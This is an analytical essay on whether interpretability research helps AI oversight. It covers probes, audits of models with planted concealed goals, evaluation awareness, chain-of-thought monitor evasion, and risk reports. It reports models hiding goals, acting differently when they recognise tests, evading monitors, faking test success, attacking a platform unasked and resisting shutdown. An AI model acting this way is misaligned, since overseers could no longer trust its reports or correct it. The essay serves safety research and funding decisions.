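The test used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 prompts of new kinds. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text designed to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests and wrapped alarming text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, while two others and some new innocent tasks appeared only in the final test.

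The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

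In another experiment, Smith and colleagues traced part of the loss to the autoencoder. When they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by about 0.001 on the training prompts and by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompts. The autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, which an average reconstruction error would not have revealed.

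The comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of their best features for separating the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others like it from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) identified this kind of flaw equally well with simpler methods, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders as probes.

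The DeepMind team later said it had made tactical errors. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do, and it thought proxy tasks would have taught it more, sooner. Later evidence supports this view. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

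Other work has found a limit to the linear probe's success. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might contain concepts A and B together, and B and C together, but never A and C. If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, there may be no linear rule that separates all the activations that need different labels, so a probe that was perfect in training can fail on A with C. Sparse autoencoders also failed on such combinations, but a related technique that searches for the best features separately for each activation recovered the underlying concepts. DeepMind's test on new jailbreaks was demanding, but it couldn't cover every kind of novelty.

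Autoencoders did better in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used them to describe how two collections of text differ, at between an eighth and half the cost of using a language model. They also found unexpected correlations more reliably. The March 2025 result is therefore strong evidence against funding autoencoders to detect properties that people can already label, but much weaker evidence against funding them to find something nobody has thought of.

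### Searching for a planted goal

An alignment audit looks for unwanted goals or behaviour that nobody expected in a model, often before release. Auditors of an ordinary model may never learn what they missed. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore planted a goal in a model, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds chocolate to recipes, and asked other researchers to find the goal.

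According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the developers planted the goal by first training the model on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

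Four teams then investigated without knowing the goal, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the winning teams had both the parameters and the training data, and no team had only one of the two. The invented documents nearly stated the answer, and an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was a strong baseline. Luck is also hard to rule out with four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

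One technique in the experiment didn't require looking inside the model. The model had learned to keep its secret when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when researchers made it write the user's next message.

AI agents can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. Agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for those documents. In a real audit, such documents might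 be very rare or might not exist.

### What agents find with and without interpretability

Anthropic's researchers removed that advantage in 2026 by training a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and a new sparse autoencoder on general text alone. They then gave different sets of tools to an auditing agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to do more than list the audited model's odd habits; it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

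According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no training data won 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The method also helped when agents could search all the training data. When they could search only the earlier training text, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search did well and the method added nothing.

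This is better evidence for interpretability than the human teams' success, although some design choices favoured the new method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model at a layer where earlier research had already found a relevant feature. Versions of the method trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. An outside group should repeat the test with rules fixed in advance. Even with the method, the agent failed in at least 85% of attempts.

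A broader benchmark gives less encouraging results for white-box methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

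| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

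The three best tools are all black-box methods. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

One case shows why the choice of baseline matters. An agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. A proposal that compared the autoencoder only with chat could report an eightfold improvement and omit that these black-box tools did better.

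Some of the failures came from how the agent used the tools. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A funder may therefore get more from paying someone to make an existing tool usable than paying for another tool.

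AuditBench came out before natural language autoencoders and did not include them, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The tasks also differ. Many of AuditBench's behaviours appear in the model's output if someone finds the right prompt, while Anthropic's agents had to identify the motive behind dozens of quirks. Neither benchmark shows how well the tools would find a goal that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training like theirs may leave traces that make a model easier to audit.

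### Dead salmon and random networks

Steering towards honesty did badly in AuditBench partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the agent then investigated. A method that finds a fault in every model is no use to an auditor, even if it is often right about the models that do have faults.

In a famous 2009 example of this problem, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Some brain regions appeared to respond, because the standard analysis tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 600 tests on pure noise will produce about 30 apparent discoveries. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00008 for 600 tests.

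*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the effect in BERT, a small, old language model. The researchers used a version with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for signs of whether each review was favourable. They found apparently significant correlations, and a simple probe predicted the answer better than chance. Other studies have used sparse autoencoders, and even causal methods, to get plausible results from random networks.

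Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, but a probe can still beat chance by a wide margin on a random network. Random parameters scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe may pick up traces of "awful" or "superb" that are really there but don't come from the network's training.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself. Suppose researchers run the same method on B random copies, and r of them score at least as well as the trained network. The probability of so good a result if training made no difference is then

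p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If one copy matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. In probing experiments, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It also takes little compute, because it doesn't require retraining the model. Some variants, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take no more compute than a single run, so applicants have little excuse for leaving them out.

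A random control doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a model has two circuits, either of which can produce the right answer alone. A researcher who switches off everything except the first circuit will see the answer survive and may conclude that this circuit is the explanation. A researcher who keeps only the second will reach the opposite conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to predict the results of many such experiments:

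L(e) = average over experiments q of D(what the network does in q, what e predicts)

D measures the size of the error. The evidence identifies a single explanation only if no other has an equally low L. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them or add experiments that distinguish between them. In the example, switching off the first circuit alone would show that the answer doesn't depend on it. According to the paper, researchers should also state how much their results vary with the data and settings they chose.

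The equivalent control for an audit is a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an automated agent examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. They caught all three sabotage models and flagged neither benign one. The sabotage models had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. Two controls are also very few, since an audit that wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

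### Descriptions that may be invented

False positives are especially hard to notice when a method's output is fluent English. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that training a natural language autoencoder to rebuild activations rewards descriptions that pick out the right activation, whether or not they are true. Similarly, a party guest can find "the man drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water.

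A method's descriptions can distinguish activations accurately without being the best way to classify what they represent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results for a closely related method whose descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying what the same activations represented.

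Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised the problem and, where possible, checked the method's claims against the text the model was reading. The method correctly identified the theme of a passage about Korean historical records but also named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were generally more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which supports the objection that the score doesn't reward truth.

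Those checks can't directly verify claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims auditors care about most. The researchers tested one such claim indirectly, by checking whether the descriptions indicated evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) more often when there was more reason to expect it. The descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally reduced the rate, and steering the model changed it in the expected direction. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it doesn't show that a particular sentence about a particular conversation is true, or that 26% is the correct rate.

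Researchers have since begun to change both the test and the training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines claims one by one, because users of the method still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a weakness in the score itself. If one description implies that a value is either 1 or −1, and another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same spread, the best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected error. Training therefore does not favor the more accurate description. Their training method rewards descriptions for predicting the whole range of possible activations, and it limited the growth of invented claims in three families of open models.

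*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) scores these autoencoders on audit tasks, such as detecting that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. The paper's changes to the method reduced false claims and improved the results, but long training can worsen performance on some of these tasks. A grant that pays for more training until the reconstruction score peaks could therefore produce a worse auditing tool. It would be better to tie payment to performance on the audit tasks, compared with a control that uses descriptions of the wrong activations.

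### Whether baselines reward tricks

Some researchers complain that judging interpretability against baselines favors useful tricks over understanding. Interpretability projects have to do the work of studying a model's internals, and are then compared on a single score with methods that don't. A project that revealed how a model represents its goals might lose its funding if it detected deception no better than a simple probe.

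This is partly right. The linear probe that outperformed DeepMind's autoencoders detects harmful intent almost perfectly but explains very little about how Gemma represents it. The best tools in AuditBench are ways of trying many prompts. Even natural language autoencoders, which did best in Anthropic's test, don't show which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

A proxy task can measure understanding if researchers design it to. In Anthropic's audit, the new method helped agents identify the motive behind the model's quirks, which was the criterion for success, but it did not help them find significantly more quirks. If the researchers had counted quirks instead, the method would have looked almost worthless. The DeepMind team's experience in 2024 also suggests that dropping practical tests doesn't ensure that research improves understanding. The team spent months trying to improve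 reconstruction and, by its own account, learned little about whether autoencoders could explain any activation in interpretable terms.

The complaint therefore applies more to badly chosen tasks than to baselines in general. A funder can ask an applicant who promises understanding for a prediction that a rival explanation would get wrong. One such test changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the message that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian. It took almost no effort and tested understanding rather than performance.

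Exploratory work needs more freedom because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts it from the statistical framework for that reason. A funder can reasonably pay for some exploratory work without a benchmark, as long as nobody presents the hypotheses as findings before they have passed a test.

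## How limited understanding weakens developers' oversight

Long before anyone can fully explain a model, its developer has to decide whether it passed its alignment tests, which check whether it acts as the developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. The developer also has to judge whether monitoring software would notice misbehaviour, how large a risk to report to the public, and whether to release the model. Each decision involves a guess about why the model behaves as it does, because the developer is trying to predict its behaviour in untested situations.

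| Decision | What behaviour can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a clean test result | The model behaved well in those scenarios | Whether it did so because it recognised a test |
| Trust a monitor | The monitor caught misbehaviour in trials | Whether the model can plan something without writing it down |
| Publish a low risk rating | No catastrophe has happened, and the safeguards worked when tested | Whether the model has a harmful tendency that has not yet appeared |
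| Release a new model | It breaks fewer rules than the last one | Whether it is better behaved or harder to catch |

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness can make a clean test result almost uninformative. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, misbehaves at rate m₁ on those and at rate m₂ on the rest. The developer sees

observed rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₂

but mainly wants to know m₂, which is usually closer to the rate in real use. Take a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise. If it recognised no tests, 36 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognised 90% of them, the developer would need about 370. If it recognised them all, no number would be enough.

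In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it also showed signs of recognising them as tests. Researchers reduced that awareness with a steering vector derived from test-like and realistic prompts. When they repeated the tests, misalignment rose to about 8%. Because the scenarios were the same, some of the earlier good behaviour probably depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

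The 8% doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved for customers, because alignment tests tempt a model in ways that most conversations don't. Steering can also affect more than its target, so the vector might have inflated the figure by weakening the model's caution along with its suspicion of being tested. The figure could instead be too low if some of that suspicion remained. On a later Claude model, similar steering reduced remarks about being tested but had little effect on misalignment. That model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or the steering may have suppressed the remarks without removing the suspicion, and the transcripts alone can't show which.

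Counting a model's remarks about being tested works only if the model makes them. Natural language autoencoders pointed to awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 had not stated. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the model's awareness was so high that Apollo Research could not meaningfully assess its alignment. The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos went further and acted on its awareness without any sign of it in its chain of thought.

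Anthropic has since measured how often its models suspect a test without saying so. Its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internals found that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The reported figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is 43%, but it counts only transcripts in which the model's awareness is connected to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings show such a connection. By that standard, earlier rates were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

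Read literally, this means that a belief about being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's behaviour in more than four audits out of ten. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or it might take a risk it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The objection is fair, and it matters to funders because a better detector of awareness would make the 43% figure more accurate without establishing how far the developer should discount the audit.

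Developers could start, with little extra work, by reporting misbehaviour separately for transcripts above and below the threshold of 6. The comparison would be rough because the scenarios a model recognises as tests are probably the more contrived ones. Repeating the same scenarios with awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, gives a better comparison but requires access to the model's activations.

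Making tests more realistic, the obvious black-box remedy, has had mixed results. Longterm Wiki cites work in which models detected tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer would reject) with a probability of 0.90–0.98, and rewriting the scenarios lowered this only to 0.80–0.90. It also reports that test awareness rises with model size across 15 open models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

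Training may add to the problem by making models more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers removed examples that showed this awareness from the training data for an anti-scheming method, but awareness still rose during a very short training run. According to Longterm Wiki, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% with anti-scheming training, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both pairs of figures describe the same runs, and the measurement also caught awareness that the model didn't state, then awareness was too rare to explain most of the improvement.

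### Monitors that rely on written reasoning

Once a model is in use, much of its oversight falls to monitors, which are usually other AI models that read its actions and chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Researchers measure monitorability by giving a monitor transcripts in which they already know whether the model misbehaved. A simple score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of good runs left alone)

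A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones scores about 0.86, while one that flags every run scores zero. Comparisons between models should also account for how much each model writes, because longer outputs usually give the monitor more evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor even with that allowance. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease", with significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release. The Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a harmless example of unwritten reasoning. A model that can do more of this reasoning needs to write less in its chain of thought.

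A related metric, chain-of-thought controllability, measures how far a model can shape its written reasoning when instructed to. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that this rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra and describes the change as an improvement. But the increase is bad for monitoring, since a model with that much control can leave things out of its reasoning. Anthropic evidently sees the connection too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists headings from those models' system card, which place controllability under "evasive abilities".

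OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers told it to try. The testers saw no sign of it hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The tests therefore don't show that Astra evades monitors in ordinary work. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

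The cause of Astra's loss of monitorability is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a network pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so more of the computation is hidden. OpenAI attributes the loss mostly or entirely to other causes, but a review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, doubts this. The answer affects what to fund. If the architecture is responsible, developers could preserve monitorability by avoiding it. If the loss comes with general capability, every developer will face it and will need another source of evidence for oversight.

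Astra's release also shows how behaviour can look better while oversight gets harder. For *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a test from one of the year's security incidents to see whether a model stays within its limits when a task is very hard or impossible. Without safeguards, Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Lower monitorability alone can't explain the result, because a monitor can see that a model has crossed a boundary without reading its reasoning. But the result doesn't show whether training changed a general tendency to overstep or only the response to situations like that incident. To find out, a developer could try many dissimilar scenarios or look for what changed inside the model. Looking inside the model would be especially useful if Astra recognises such scenarios as tests.

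Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, and it took almost no resources. As this approach becomes less effective, additional white-box work becomes more valuable, even if its own methods don't improve. Recurrent depth may also cause problems for those methods, since many of them assume that each layer runs once per token. Someone would have to adapt them, and only OpenAI can provide the access needed to do this for Astra.

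### What a risk report rests on

AI companies now publish documents arguing that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. Several concern things the company can observe or test without looking inside a model. For example, the report claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards such as monitoring, isolated test environments and code review would probably stop harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts.

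Evidence about internals is most relevant to the third claim, that it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is still unknown to Anthropic. The report supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Interpretability contributes to the assessment. Anthropic calls interpretability an important part of its methodology and says that all recent system cards include interpretability evidence. The other three arguments depend largely on track record and knowledge of the training.

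The independence of these arguments matters as much as their number. Suppose a clean record for earlier models and a clean assessment of the new model are each five times as likely if Anthropic's training works as if it doesn't. If the two results are independent, together they multiply the odds that training works by 25. If both came out clean mainly because the models recognised their tests, the second result would add little and the factor would stay near 5. Readings of activations can be wrong too, but often for different reasons, so they may be more useful than another round of behavioural tests. The report lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that models may have stronger covert abilities. A model could hide such abilities by underperforming on purpose, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report,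 points out that this is hard to detect.

The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low" because Anthropic was more uncertain after the security incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic learned from the incidents that its understanding of its models was less reliable than it had thought, but not exactly where it was wrong. When a rating rises for that reason, it is hard to lower it again by running more of the same tests.

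Another laboratory could repeat many of the behavioural tests through an ordinary customer account, but outsiders have to take the evidence about internals largely on trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. Reviewers who work only from the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic describes, but they can't examine the activations.

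METR had much more access for a second review. It saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Company records and staff can provide evidence on such questions without anyone studying the models' internals. A government that wants better risk reports might therefore gain more at first from funding access than from funding new interpretability methods.

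Release deadlines also limit how long developers have to understand a model. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it as an agent, according to jc-aiwiki. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, one of which replayed a week of real internal coding requests under monitoring. A probe trained in advance can inform a decision like this, but a method that takes a month to explain one prompt is too slow, however good the explanation.

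Someone then has to interpret the results, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's judgements about whether a slightly stronger model crosses a risk threshold are "ultimately a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but objects that readers don't know what result would have changed the decision. The same concern applies to interpretability, because a finding can affect a release only if the developer has decided what it would do about a bad one.

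### A public goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, many with dates. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company promises updates on its progress and says that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The company's incentive to meet the goals is therefore mostly reputational.

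One goal in the May 2026 version relied on interpretability. By 1 October, Anthropic was to carry out systematic alignment assessments that included interpretability findings, and to test its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals work best. It reported that it had done much of what it had promised, but had made less use than it intended of misaligned models to challenge its arguments. It also stopped routinely running a check on samples of training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

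None of the Roadmap's current goals mentions interpretability. The closest substitute is a plan to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, with central records of what people and models do in all critical AI development, and AI systems that search those records for trouble. Anthropic still expects consistent alignment audits by the time AI can automate large research teams, a point it considers plausible as soon as early 2027, but the Roadmap no longer sets a date for them.

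Anthropic still uses interpretability methods in its assessments, but outsiders have lost a dated commitment they could check. The Roadmap's goal for testing safeguards shows what a better commitment might look like. Anthropic set out to build an automated attacker that would outperform the people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It then compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards, and the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. An interpretability goal could be just as concrete. For example, it could require auditors with white-box tools to find planted goals in a set share of attempts, and to do better than auditors with the best black-box tools.

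### The case for relying on tests

Many technologies were in wide use before anyone understood them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody worked out its main mechanism until 1971. Doctors judged it by its effects on patients. By the same reasoning, a developer needs to know how often and how badly a model fails, and can leave it to scientists to explain why.

Behavioural evidence has recently been effective at revealing misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitors, and around 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete, but its written reasoning mentioned the removal. Rein (2026) observes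 in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the year's misalignment incidents also left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In a case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Testing AI has some advantages over testing in medicine. A developer can run identical copies of a model on a million cases, change one word and run them again, whereas a drug trial can't give the same patient the same illness twice.

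The comparison with aspirin fails because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial, as a capable model might. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better precedent. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software. This supports testing, but the cars had already been polluting for years. Monitoring real use finds problems after they have begun to do harm, and some of the harm that worries AI developers would be irreversible. A capable model may also detect signs that its real use is being monitored, and behave differently as a result.

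A chemist also doesn't adjust a molecule after each trial until it passes, but developers keep training their models, and the training may resemble the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. A medical regulator and a manufacturer can at least agree on what counts as a cured patient, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

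Behavioural oversight also depends on reliable records. Rein warns that records are useful only if the agent can't tamper with them, and recommends treating the systems that store and display them as critical to security. This is a reason to fund ordinary security engineering as well as interpretability, and where the logs are badly protected, the engineering should probably come first.

Testing is probably enough for the health adviser, because its fault is frequent and visible in the text, and the adviser has no apparent reason to hide it. Tests give much weaker evidence about a highly capable agent that works on its developer's own systems, because one rare act could do great damage and the agent may recognise the tests.

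## Allocating by model capability

A highly capable agent at work on its developer's own systems is the kind of case that leads people to rank models by capability. Their argument has three premises:

1. More capable models can do more harm.
2. More capable models are harder to oversee from their behaviour.
3. Understanding a model's internals takes years, so researchers have to start well before anyone needs the results.

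They conclude that interpretability research should concentrate on the most capable models and grow as those models improve.

An incident from July 2026 supports the premise that more capable models can do more harm. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. If expected harm is the chance that a model misbehaves multiplied by the damage it then does, it rises with capability even when that chance stays the same.

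Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but it is obviously unreliable. Capable models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability also suggests this trend.

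Starting early helps only if what researchers learn from today's models still applies to later ones, an assumption that supporters of the argument seldom state. But if everything they learned applied to any model, they could study small, cheap models instead of starting with the most capable ones. The argument is therefore strongest if knowledge carries over well from one leading model to the next but poorly from small models to large ones.

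### The race and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence. He bet strongly that within 5–10 years, by 2030–35, the field would produce an "MRI for AI". This check-up would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which could be several years before the check-up is ready. Anthropic therefore aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

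In December 2026, interpretability is still far from that target. Even with Anthropic's best new tool, auditing agents without access to training data missed the planted motive in most attempts, and no current method can rule out hidden goals. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has about 13 months left, but its Frontier Safety Roadmap does not include the target.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its approach more clearly than its goal. It has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, but one of its main projects, according to Lindsey, is detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, which is close to the 2027 goal. Budgets still shouldn't assume that a reliable scanner will exist by the end of 2027.

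### Turning capability into a rule

To allocate by capability, a manager has to choose a measure of capability, set thresholds on it and decide what interpretability work to do at each threshold. A general benchmark score makes models easy to compare but is little help in judging how dangerous they are. A test of one dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, measures the danger more directly but is harder to run well. The manager could also ask whether a new model is much more capable than the last one the team studied.

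AI companies already use thresholds to decide on safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do |
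|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make them | Filters, access controls, security and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses |
| New types of such weapons | The model can replace the few specialists able to design them | The same protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, it has extensive access, and it has moderate autonomy and capacity for subterfuge | Public reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
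| Automated research and development | The model can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", along with security and monitoring projects |

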